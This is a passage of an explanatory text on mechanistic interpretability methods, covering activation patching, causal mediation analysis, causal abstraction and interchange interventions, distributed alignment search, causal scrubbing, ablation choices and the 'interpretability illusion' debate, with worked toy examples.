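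A researcher can also do the reverse, inserting a component's Germany value into the France run to see whether this disrupts the answer "Paris". The two tests can give different results, so using only one could miss a component that matters. Suppose a model has two components that both represent the country, and it answers "Paris" if either has its France value. Inserting one component's France value into the Germany run would restore "Paris", but inserting one component's Germany value into the France run would not disrupt it, because the other component would still have its France value. If the model needed both France values to answer "Paris", patching one component would disrupt the answer in the France run but would not restore it in the Germany run.

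Patching is better at showing where information is than what it is. If patching a component changes the answer to "Paris", the component might carry the country, or it might carry the answer that earlier layers have already worked out. One way to find out is to patch the same France value into a different question, such as which language people speak in Germany. If the component carries the country, the output should change to "French". Researchers extend this reasoning to test hypotheses about a network's whole algorithm.

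Harding adds that patching changes only one property if the two prompts differ only in that property and the network has represented it correctly in the run that supplies the activation. Two prompts that differ only in the name of a country are easy to write, but two that differ only in whether "waltzes" is a noun would be much harder.

### Direct and indirect effects

Patching applies causal mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. Suppose a drug helps patients recover but also gives them headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches also affects recovery. Aspirin is then a mediator. The total effect of the drug is the change in recovery when patients take it. The direct effect is the change when they take the drug but use as much aspirin as they would have used without the drug. The indirect effect is the change when they don't take the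 drug but use as much aspirin as they would have used with the drug.

In a network, a component corresponds to the aspirin. A researcher can measure all three effects by changing the input, setting the component to the value it had in another run, or doing both.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used the method to study gender bias in GPT-2, which OpenAI had released the year before. The 2024 version of *The Quest for the Right Mediator* credits their work with popularising interventions on the components of language models. One of their prompts was "The nurse said that". GPT-2 gave the next word a 3.1 per cent chance of being "he" and a 22.4 per cent chance of being "she", a ratio y of 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the chances became 31.5 and 2.4 per cent, and the ratio rose to 13.1. They measured effects as proportional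 changes, so the total effect was

13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

To find the indirect effect through one neuron, they kept the word "nurse" but gave the neuron the value it had taken for "man". For the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" but kept the neuron at its value for "nurse". Suppose, using invented numbers, that y was 0.21 in the first case and 12.6 in the second. The indirect effect would be 0.21 / 0.14 − 1 = 0.5 and the direct effect 12.6 / 0.14 − 1 = 89. Their sum is 89.5, a little less than the total effect of 92.6. In a non-linear network the two effects need not add up to the total, because the neuron may matter more after the word is changed than before. Vig and colleagues were therefore surprised that the effects they measured nearly did.

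The study used 2,873 sentences like this one, made from 17 templates and 169 occupations. The average total effect was about 112 in the small version of GPT-2 and 225 in the largest. It was 0.1 in a version with random parameters, so the bias came from training.

A second experiment looked at attention heads, the attention mechanisms that work in parallel in each layer. It used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which a model might continue with "was caring" if it takes "she" to mean the nurse, or "was screaming" if it takes "she" to mean the farmer. The researchers swapped "she" for "he" and measured how much of the resulting change passed through each head. The shorter conference version, *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, reports that a small number of heads in the middle layers had much larger indirect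 effects than the rest.

These experiments located components that carry the effect of changing a word, which is slightly different from locating a stereotype. Unlike "nurse", "man" is male by definition and does not name an occupation. The model might therefore use a neuron with a large indirect effect to match pronouns to any noun, including "king" or "aunt". Switching that neuron off could reduce the bias but might also make the model worse at choosing pronouns when the text states someone's gender.

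### Probing for the effect of a patch

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) also combines probes with interventions. It studies the chains of thought that two open-weight language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, write out as reasoning before they answer. Patching in an activation from some point in the chain sometimes leads a model to the right answer. The researchers trained probes to predict from an activation whether its patch would succeed.

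Patches from early in the chain succeed more often than patches from later in the chain, so a probe could do well by recognising where an activation came from. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels "succeeded" and "failed" among activations from the same position and trained a second set of probes on the shuffled labels. This adapts Hewitt and Liang's idea, using positions in place of words. The real probes had a higher AUC than the control probes in all 50 comparisons, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen.

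The labels in this study are the results of interventions, whereas Hewitt and Liang's came from linguists. An accurate probe is therefore evidence about what an activation can do when inserted into another run. But it shows only that a pattern is associated with successful patches. To test whether that pattern makes a patch work, a researcher would have to add or remove the probe's direction alone and see whether the answer changes.

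## Testing a causal model of what a network computes

Anyone with a trained network's parameters can list every multiplication and addition behind its output, and can calculate what a change to any activation would do. In that sense, the low-level causal facts are all known. But a list of several billion multiplications does not help a person understand why the network behaves as it does or what it will do next. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) start from this puzzle in *Causal Abstraction*.

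One proposal is to look for a much simpler causal model that is still true of the network and whose variables people can understand. The model must reproduce the network's outputs and also correctly predict what happens when someone intervenes inside the network. The second requirement is needed because many different algorithms can produce the same outputs.

### Causal abstraction

The network N and the simple model H are structural causal models without error terms, since both are deterministic. An alignment between them specifies, for each variable X in H, a set of the network's activations, Π_X, and a function τ_X that translates the values of those activations into a value of X. The sets do not overlap, and some activations may belong to none of them.

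Let N(x; i) be the values of all the network's activations when it runs on input x under an intervention i, and define H(x; i) in the same way. H is a causal abstraction of N under the alignment if, for every input x and every intervention i on the aligned sets,

τ(N(x; i)) = H(τ(x); τ(i))

where τ applies all the translations at once. On the left, we intervene on the network and translate the result. On the right, we translate the input and the intervention first, then run H. The two must agree.

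Researchers can't check every intervention on a large network, and they seldom know τ_X for a variable in the middle of a computation. An interchange intervention avoids the second problem by patching both models in parallel. We choose a base input b and a source input s. We run the network on b but set the activations in Π_X to the values they take on s, and we run H on b but set X to the value it takes on s. Then we compare the two outputs. We don't need to know how the activations encode X, because running both models on s gives us matching values to patch in.

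Interchange-intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of these tests in which the outputs agree. With n possible inputs,

IIA = (1/n²) Σ_b Σ_s [ N_out(b; Π_X ← s) = H_out(b; X ← s) ]

The subscript "out" means only the outputs are compared, the arrow means "takes its value from the run on", and the square brackets equal 1 if the two outputs are the same and 0 otherwise. In practice, researchers estimate IIA from a random sample of pairs. They can also intervene on several variables at once, taking each one's value from its own source input.

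### An adder

A blog post by the Stanford AI Lab explains the method with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose the network always gives the right total for a + b + c, and we think it first computes S = a + b, stores the result in a hidden unit called L3, and then adds c.

If the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6), then in our model S is 3 on the base and 9 on the source. Replacing the base value of S with the source value changes the model's output from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. To test the model, we copy the activation of L3 from the source run into the base run and check whether the network also outputs 12.

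If it does, that is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the network really works like this:

- L1 = a
- L2 = b, which nothing later in the network uses
- L3 = b + c
- output = L1 + L3

On the source input, L3 is 11, so the patched output is 1 + 11 = 12. This matches the wrong hypothesis's prediction because all three numbers rise by 3 between the two inputs. With (4, 5, 9) as the source, the hypothesis still predicts 12, but the network outputs 1 + 14 = 15.

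If the inputs are random digits from 0 to 9, the hypothesis and the network agree only when a and c change by the same amount. The IIA is therefore 6.7 per cent, even though the network adds perfectly. The hypothesis also fails when S is aligned with other units. For example, moving L1 and L2 together brings in the new a but keeps the old b + c.

A perfect score does not show that the network computes a + b as a separate step. Another network might store a, b and c in separate units and add them all in one step at the end. If we align S with the units for a and b together, the IIA is still 100 per cent. H is a causal abstraction of this network, because τ_S is allowed to add two activations and every prediction about S is correct, but it would be misleading to say that the network first adds a and b. We could find out that a and b are stored separately by moving the unit for a alone, which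 would be impossible if the network stored only the sum.

### Directions instead of units

A hypothesis can also fail because we looked for its variables in the wrong place. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example, a network that computes "p and q" with 1 for true and 0 for false:

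h1 = 0.94p − 0.34q and h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network outputs "true" if h1 + h2 is greater than 1.8, which happens only when p and q are both 1. Suppose we align p with h1 and q with h2. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, moving p should change the output to "true". Moving h1 gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still outputs "false".

The two equations rotate the point (p, q) by 20 degrees. Rotating the activations back by 20 degrees gives two coordinates that equal p and q exactly. We can then swap the first coordinate, rotate forward again and let the network continue. The activations are now 0.60 and 1.28, their sum is 1.88, and the answer is "true". The network does represent both variables, each along a direction that involves both units.

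In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search, the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns one:

1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and record the activations h of one layer in each run.
2. Multiply both by a rotation matrix R to get new coordinates, z = Rh.
3. Replace the coordinates assigned to the variable in the base run with those from the source run.
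4. Rotate back with R⁻¹ and run the remaining layers.
5. Use gradient descent to adjust R, but not the network, so that the output moves closer to what H predicts.

After many such steps, the researchers measure IIA on pairs of inputs not used to train R. Coordinates that belong to no variable keep their base values. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes these coordinates as a subspace for activity that does not affect the behaviour under study.

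Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of objects share the same relation, either "same" or "different". The answer is yes for AABB, where both pairs match, and for ABCD, where neither does, but no for AABC, where only the first does. They hypothesised that the network first judges each pair and then compares the judgements. The search found an alignment with an IIA of 100 per cent. They could not break the representation of "the first pair matches" down into separate representations of the two objects, so the network seemed to compute the relation itself.

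In a second task, a language model had to decide whether one sentence implies another that differs from it in a single word. The hypothesis included a variable for whether the differing word in the first sentence implies the one in the second, as "dog" implies "mammal". The IIA was again 100 per cent, but this time the part aligned with the variable contained separate representations of the two words, much like the adder that stores a and b without adding them.

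### How a language model checks a price

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, extended the method so that it also learns how many coordinates each variable needs. They applied it to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave Alpaca the price of an item and asked it to say yes only if the price was between two given amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars. Alpaca answered correctly 85 per cent of the time.

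They tested four hypotheses, all of which describe ways to solve the task perfectly:

| Hypothesis: the model first works out... | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.85 or more | about 0.50 |
| whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.85 or more | about 0.50 |
| the midpoint between the limits | about 0.72 | about 0.60 |
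| the whole interval, as one variable | about 0.72 | about 0.60 |

An invented pair of prompts shows how demanding a single test can be. The base prompt has a price of 1.00 and limits of 2.00 and 6.00, so the right answer is no because the price is too low. The source prompt has a price of 9.00 and limits of 3.00 and 8.00, so the answer is again no, but because the price is too high. If the first hypothesis is correct, copying the value of "above the lower limit" from the source to the base should produce a yes, even though the right answer to each prompt by itself is no.

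The rotation matrix has 16.8 million adjustable numbers, but the search did not make every hypothesis fit equally well. The midpoint and interval hypotheses had the same freedom and did worse. Their scores were still about halfway between the random baseline and Alpaca's own accuracy, so a moderately high IIA is not good evidence for a hypothesis. The two successful hypotheses are compatible, since the one with a single variable is a less detailed version of the one with two. Wu and colleagues also found that the alignment held up when they changed the inputs and the instructions.

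A low score would have been harder to interpret. The hypothesis might be false, or gradient descent might have missed a good rotation.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed another test, called causal scrubbing. It replaces activations only in ways that should not affect the output if the hypothesis is true. If L3 holds a + b, then its activation on the base input (1, 2, 3) can be replaced with its activation on any other input where a + b is 3, such as (3, 0, 8), and the output should still be 6. In the network where L3 really holds b + c, its new value is 8 and the output becomes 9, so the hypothesis fails. Components that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant receive activations from random inputs.

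Erik Jenner and colleagues, in a comparison on the Alignment Forum, show that causal scrubbing and interchange interventions can each accept a hypothesis that the other rejects. Scrubbing uses the hypothesis only to choose the replacements and never compares the hypothesis's output with the network's. In an adder whose L3 holds a + b, the false model "multiply S by c" passes scrubbing because it allows the same replacements as the true model "add c to S". An interchange intervention with the original inputs refutes the false model, which predicts 9 × 3 = 27 when the network gives 12. Scrubbing also always accepts the hypothesis that every component matters, along with all the information in it, because that hypothesis permits no replacements.

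Scrubbing also usually compares average results. If the replacements raise the output by 2 on half of the inputs and lower it by 2 on the rest, the average is unchanged, but each of these cases is a failure under IIA.

Scrubbing can be stricter in another respect. A component often affects the output by several routes, and scrubbing makes a separate copy of the component for each route. Each copy can take its value from a different input. This creates combinations of activations that ordinary interchange interventions cannot produce, and some hypotheses fail only on those combinations. However, the computation required can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis. A commenter on the comparison saw the copies mainly as a way to state more precise hypotheses rather than as a stricter test. For example, a hypothesis could say that one attention head matters only through its effect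 on one later head.

Both tests measure only the final output, so they can accept a hypothesis that includes steps the network doesn't perform, as long as those steps don't affect the output. Early versions of the interchange method were also weak because they replaced only one variable at a time. Suppose three units each compute the answer and the output follows the majority. Replacing any one of them doesn't change the output, which fits the false hypothesis that none of them matters. The test would have to replace two at once to show that this hypothesis is false.

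Interchange interventions seem the better test of a claim about which algorithm a network follows, because the hypothesis has to predict a new output and not just the absence of a change. Causal scrubbing suits a more modest claim about which information matters for the network's performance.

### When the alignment can be any function

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. The adder shows what can happen without the restriction. In the network where L3 holds b + c, the hypothesis that it first computes a + b had an IIA of 6.7 per cent. Now define new coordinates:

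z1 = L1 + L2, z2 = L3 − L2 and z3 = L1

These equal a + b, c and a. On the base input (1, 2, 3) they are 3, 3 and 1. On the source input (4, 5, 9), z1 is 9. We replace z1 in the base run with this 9 and convert back, which gives L1 = 1, L2 = 9 − 1 = 8 and L3 = 3 + 8 = 11. The network's output is 1 + 11 = 12, as the hypothesis predicts, and the same procedure works for every pair of inputs. The IIA has risen to 100 per cent, which no rotation could have achieved here, although the network is the same. It rose because the conversion takes b from L2, a unit that the network ignores, and uses it to calculate a new value for L3.

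Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a far more general result. If the alignment may use any reversible function of each layer's activations, then any algorithm for a task passes every interchange intervention on any network, under five assumptions:

- It is possible to number the inputs one by one, as with texts or digital images.
- In every layer, different inputs always produce different activations.
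- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption means that the activations determine the input. An unrestricted function of the activations can therefore compute the value that the algorithm's variable would have and put it in a separate coordinate. After the swap, the reverse function can produce activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist.

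The theorem does not cover untrained networks, because of the fifth assumption. The evidence about them comes from experiments in which Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the park, and Ben gave a ball to", where the next word should be "Anna". The hypothesised algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. With the reversible network, IIA reached 100 per cent on models with random parameters, which could not do the task at all. With rotations, the largest model's IIA rose during training roughly as its performance did.

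In another experiment, researchers trained a network to compute "(A and B) or (B and C)" by holding the values of "A and B" and "B and C" in its second layer. A different algorithm, "B and (A or C)", always gives the same answer. With rotations at that layer, the IIA was nearly perfect for the algorithm the network was trained to follow and only about 0.75 for the other one. With the flexible alignment, it was nearly perfect for both. The same thing happened when they trained a network on the other algorithm. Because the test could not distinguish the two algorithms when it used the flexible alignment, that version is not much use for explaining networks whose algorithm is unknown.

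The theorem guarantees only that a suitable function exists, and gradient descent may not find it. In the task with two pairs of objects, one hypothesis was that the network copies the first object and does everything else later. The IIA for this hypothesis stayed near 50 per cent even with the flexible alignment. The alignment could fit the hypothesis on a training set of 1,000 examples but not on one of 1.28 million, probably because the alignment was still too small to represent such a complicated function.

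### Restricting the map and changing the inputs

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) compare the theorem to an old argument by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object carries out almost any computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this conclusion for neural networks. If any alignment is allowed, the network does implement the algorithm, in the minimal sense that someone who knew the alignment could control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every true claim of this kind is a good explanation. People who ask how a network works usually want to know what it will do with inputs they have not tried.

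Suppose a child can tell whether two pairs of pictures match, meaning that both pairs are "same" or both are "different". If we explain this by saying that the child first judges each pair, we would expect the child to succeed with pictures of arrows too, even after seeing only shapes and faces. An alignment that works by recognising individual inputs gives us no reason to expect success on new ones.

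One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this reply. In their main tests on Pythia, they trained and tested the alignment on different sentences, but the two sets could share names. When they used entirely different names in the two sets, the flexible alignment no longer worked on the untrained model. It still worked perfectly on the trained model, and rotations also worked reasonably well there.

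However, the new inputs have to differ in kind from the training inputs. In the experiment with two equivalent algorithms, the test inputs were new random draws from the same distribution as the training inputs, and the flexible alignment fitted both algorithms on them almost perfectly. Fresh samples from the same distribution are therefore not enough to reject a false hypothesis. Even the test with new names showed only that the trained model differs from an untrained one. It did not compare two algorithms that would both handle new names correctly.

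The other reply is to restrict the alignment. Allowing only rotations did separate the two algorithms, and the restriction is plausible because the next layer of a network begins by computing weighted sums, which can easily pick out information that lies along a direction. But it assumes that networks store information this way, which is sometimes false. Róbert Csordás and colleagues found that small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, can store a sequence of symbols in a way that no linear map can separate. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no such case for a causal variable in a large pretrained language model. Sutter and colleagues also lean towards the linear results for Pythia but admit that they cannot justify this formally. They add that even rotations sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, so a rotation may also learn part of the task.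 Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks to address the same difficulty with probes.

Two papers from 2026 impose stronger restrictions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* uses linear maps and limits how much they can stretch the activations, which stops a map from amplifying a weak signal into what looks like a full variable. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* simplifies a network by replacing some of its mechanisms, and the remaining activations are the variables of the simpler model. It learns no alignment, so a high IIA cannot be the result of a flexible map, but the variables may be no easier to understand than the units of the original network.

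*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) points out that agreement between two models under all matched interventions does not show where in the network each variable is. To locate the variables, the alignment must also give each one a separate block of activations. The adder meets that requirement only after the coordinate conversion, since a + b has no block of its own in the original units.

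## When changing a network's activations is not a clean intervention

Ablation, steering and patching all overwrite activations while a network runs, so they are always interventions by Pearl's definition. But researchers usually want to know about the property they think the activation carries, such as whether a subject is plural, and how the network uses that property on ordinary text.

A perfect intervention on an activation can be a poor intervention on a property the activation carries. The intervention is fat-handed if the activation also carries something else that affects the output. It can also put the network in a state that no input produces, and its behaviour there may be a bad guide to how it normally works.

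### Choosing a replacement value

Zero ablation sets a component's activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average. Researchers also often use resampling, which replaces the activation with the one the component has on another input picked at random.

Here is an invented network whose output is the sum of contributions from three components. B and C each have two possible activations, which occur equally often. The last three columns give the average squared change in the output when we ablate that component alone.

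| Component | Activation | Contribution to the output | Zero | Mean | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | always 5 | the activation | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 or −2 | the activation | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| C | 3 or −3 | its absolute value | 9 | 9 | 0 |

A looks most important under zero ablation, C looks most important under mean ablation, and only B appears to matter under resampling. A adds a constant that the output needs, and this constant is the same for every input. B carries information about the input, and resampling it has twice the effect of mean ablation because resampling inserts wrong information instead of none. C's sign also carries information, but the network discards it, so resampling C has no effect. Mean ablation of C still changes the output because it sets C to its average of 0, a value C never takes.

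*Circuit Breaking* (2023) defends the mean as the best general estimate of an activation that a later component could not access. This is a good argument for B but not for C.

The choice also matters in real networks. Researchers often look for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that carries out a task. To test one, they ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the network's preference for the right answer remains. Kevin Wang and colleagues found a circuit in GPT-2 for the earlier task with Anna and Ben, in which the model has to name the person receiving the ball. With mean ablation, the circuit kept 87 per cent of the full model's preference for the right name over the other.

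Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in other ways. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation. Ablating individual connections gave much higher scores than ablating whole components, with a median well over 100 per cent. Ablating a component changes what every later component receives from it, whereas ablating a connection changes what only one receives.

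Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny network compiled from a known program, so the right circuit was known. The network computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information and makes the connection look essential, but resampling replaces it with an identical copy. Three automatic methods based on resampling had failed to recover the "correct" circuit because other researchers had defined it by zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues redefined it by resampling, all three recovered it perfectly.

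They conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. In the example with Anna and Ben, they recommend zero ablation to someone who wants the circuit to include whatever makes GPT-2 predict a name next, and mean ablation to someone who takes that for granted.

### States the network never enters

Resampling uses only activations that occur, but it combines an activation from one input with the rest of the network's state on another. That combination may never occur, just as computing marginal Shapley values can create impossible inputs.

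In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Satchel Grant and colleagues prove that this is hard to avoid. Suppose a layer has two units, and its natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Patching the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is about 1.41 from the centre. Patching individual units is certain to stay within the natural set only if that set contains every combination of the units' separate values. Among convex shapes (those without dents or holes), only a box with sides parallel to the axes meets this condition.

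Grant and colleagues then measured three common methods on language models:

- Mean-difference patching, which adds the difference between two classes' average activations.
- Replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them.
- Distributed alignment search on the price-checking task described earlier.

For each method, they used the earth mover's distance to compare the altered activations with the natural ones they were meant to imitate. This is roughly the average distance that the points in one set would have to move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, it was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. As they point out, this shows that shifts are common but not that the methods' conclusions are wrong.

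Some shifts are harmless. If the next layer computes only a + b, adding 1 to a and subtracting 1 from b does not affect it, however unusual the new pair is. Or suppose b is normally about 1 when a is low and about 3 when a is high, and later layers use only the sign of b. A patch that combines a high a with b = 1 creates a pair that never occurs naturally, but b is still positive, so the output is still correct.

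Other shifts produce the expected answer by a route the network never normally uses. Grant and colleagues give an example with four activations, h1 to h4, that feed three units:

- u1 = max(0, 0.75h1 + 0.25h2 + 0.5h4 − 0.5)
- u2 = max(0, h2 − 0.5)
- u3 = max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

The network outputs "A" if the sum of the three units is above zero and "B" otherwise. Each class has two natural states. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the states of class B.

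| State | h1 to h4 | u1 | u2 | u3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, class A | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural, class A | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural, class B | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| The same, patched | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Natural, class B | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| The same, patched | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The patch changes the answer to "A" both times, but in one case the change comes entirely from u3, which is zero in every natural state. A researcher who saw only the answers might conclude that the network distinguishes the classes along this direction. Moving that patched state to the nearest point on the line between the two class A states gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three units are zero and the answer is "B" again. This point is also the average of class A, so the network can process even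 an average of natural states quite differently from the states themselves.

A hidden route can have side effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the example, u3 and a signal from the context also feed an output for a third class, C. The patched network outputs "A", as intended, when that signal is 0.5, but it outputs "C" when the signal is 0.9, although the unpatched network would not. Testing the patch only in contexts with a weak signal would not reveal this side effect.

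As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the training of distributed alignment search. If a patched activation should represent "above the lower limit" and "below the upper limit", for example, they average natural activations from prompts where both are true. The penalty grows with the patched activation's distance from this average and with the angle between the two. On the price-checking task, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to the natural ones without reducing the accuracy of the interventions.

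They also tried applying the penalty only to the directions aligned with the hypothesis's variables. On simulated activations, this reduced the earth mover's distance along those directions from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was above 99 per cent in both cases. Alignments trained this way on one group of classes also worked better on another group. However, the penalty discourages harmless shifts as well as harmful ones, and a small shift can still activate a hidden route.

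### How a patch can activate a dormant direction

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a hidden route that methods such as distributed alignment search are liable to find. Suppose a layer has two activations, x and y, and contributes 3y to the output. On natural inputs, x is 1 or −1 depending on some property, such as which of two names comes first, and y is always 0. The x direction is disconnected, meaning that it doesn't affect the output, while the y direction is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but never varies on natural inputs.

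Now patch from a source input with activations (1, 0) into a base input with (−1, 0), along the diagonal direction v = (0.71, 0.71). Patching along a direction changes only the component in that direction:

patched = base + (v·source − v·base) v

Here v·source is 0.71 and v·base is −0.71. The difference is 1.41, and multiplying it by v gives (1, 1). The patched activations are therefore

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

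and the contribution to the output rises from 0 to 3. Patching along x alone gives (1, 0), and patching along y alone changes nothing, so the contribution is 0 in both cases. It is also 0 if we patch the whole layer. The diagonal patch works only because x supplies a difference between the inputs and the patch converts part of it into a change in y. The conversion is greatest when v is halfway between the two axes, as it is here.

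Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 on the task with Anna and Ben. In the circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues found, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 send a signal about the order of the names, and heads in later layers use it to choose the right one. Between the two sets of heads is a feed-forward block of 3,072 units. A matrix turns their activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 of the block's dimensions must be disconnected. Wang and colleagues had found that this block contributed little.

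Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find one direction in this block and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output. They patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders. The table shows how much each patch reduced the right name's logit minus the wrong name's, where logits are the scores that GPT-2 converts into probabilities. A reduction above 100 per cent means that the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

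| Patch | Reduction in preference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

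In the residual stream, the three patches had similar effects. In the feed-forward block, removing the direction's disconnected part eliminated most of its effect, and patching the whole block slightly increased the preference for the right name. The disconnected part and the rest of the direction had roughly equal lengths, 0.65 and 0.75, as the two-dimensional picture predicts.

In another test, Makelov and colleagues gave a copy of the block random weights and still found a direction in it that affected GPT-2's answers, even more strongly than the original direction did. Although the random block has learned nothing about names, it receives activations that depend on their order and can send an output to the heads that respond to it. They therefore expect similar directions in most feed-forward blocks between two components that communicate information about some property.

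Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern with facts. In a larger version of GPT-2, patching along a single direction could change the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part or patched the whole block. Their explanation also helps explain a puzzling result about ROME, a method that changes a fact by editing the matrix at the end of one block. Peter Hase and colleagues had found that ROME works even on blocks that do not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that many ROME edits closely resemble this kind of patch, so a successful edit does not show where the network stored the fact.

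### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call directions like these an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom developed distributed alignment search, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that natural activations usually vary partly in directions that the next layer ignores, so a genuine representation can have a disconnected part too.

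They try to prove this with a toy network from the original article. For an input x, its hidden units are (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. The third unit clearly carries the input to the output. By their calculation, removing the disconnected part of that unit's direction leaves only 20 per cent of a patch's effect, so the test would wrongly classify the direction as illusory.

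The shortened direction from this calculation has a length below 1. Makelov and colleagues define patching along a direction using a vector of length 1. Rescaling the direction to length 1 restores the whole effect, so patching from x = 5 into x = 1 gives an output of 5 instead of 1.8. But the supposedly illusory direction in this network, which combines the first two units, also passes the corrected test, because what remains of it lies along the same line. The toy network therefore supports neither side's view of the test.

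Wu and colleagues have a better argument about how to describe such networks. In the earlier example with x and y, the output 3y can also be written as 1.5(x + y) − 1.5(x − y). In this description, two directions carry the order of the names, and their effects normally cancel. The patch changes only one of them, which reveals a real fact about the network's causal structure.

Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is possible, but find it unlikely that so many blocks would contain strong effects that cancel almost exactly. The experiment with random weights supports them, since training could not have produced a cancelling pair in those weights. Both descriptions imply the same result for every patch. They differ on whether the direction helps to explain the network's ordinary answers, and patching the whole block suggests that it does not.

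Wu and colleagues also object that the patch in the feed-forward block changed only 4.2 per cent of answers, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that halving a preference can mean little. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers this to 0.5025, the preference has fallen by about half, but the answer is the same. But GPT-2 favoured the right name by about 33 to 1 on average, and a reduction of 46.7 per cent would bring this down to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues point out that several components usually contribute to a signal, so one of them can matter without changing the answer on its own.

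Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiments on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may not work for any other facts, and that it is consistent with an uninteresting hypothesis, "return the source's answer". A successful patch of this kind is not enough to conclude that the network stores facts along that direction.

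### What different checks can detect

Repeating an ablation with a different replacement value shows whether the result depends on that value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for example, reruns its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation. The replacement value can change the result substantially. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), a method that ranks GPT-2's attention heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored 0.603 with zero ablation and 0.753 with mean ablation.

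Intervening at a control location can rule out general disruption as the cause of an effect. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studies how a model produces a statement of its own confidence. Interventions at one position in the text had a markedly different effect from interventions at the next position, although both pushed the activations about equally far from their natural values. The size of the shift therefore cannot explain the difference, but a hidden route that starts only at the position of interest could.

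For patches along a direction, Makelov and colleagues recommend removing the disconnected part and comparing the result with a patch of the whole component. They also recommend searching in the residual stream, because earlier components cannot send information past it at the same position in the text. These precautions can expose the illusion in a feed-forward block, but the disconnected part is harder to define in the residual stream, where every direction affects some later component. Makelov and colleagues had to define it using the three attention heads they already believed were the most important.

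A simpler idea is to measure how far a patched activation is from natural ones. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags patches beyond a certain distance and classifies a flagged patch as harmful if it changes the output enough. But a patch that works through the network's normal mechanism can also meet both criteria.

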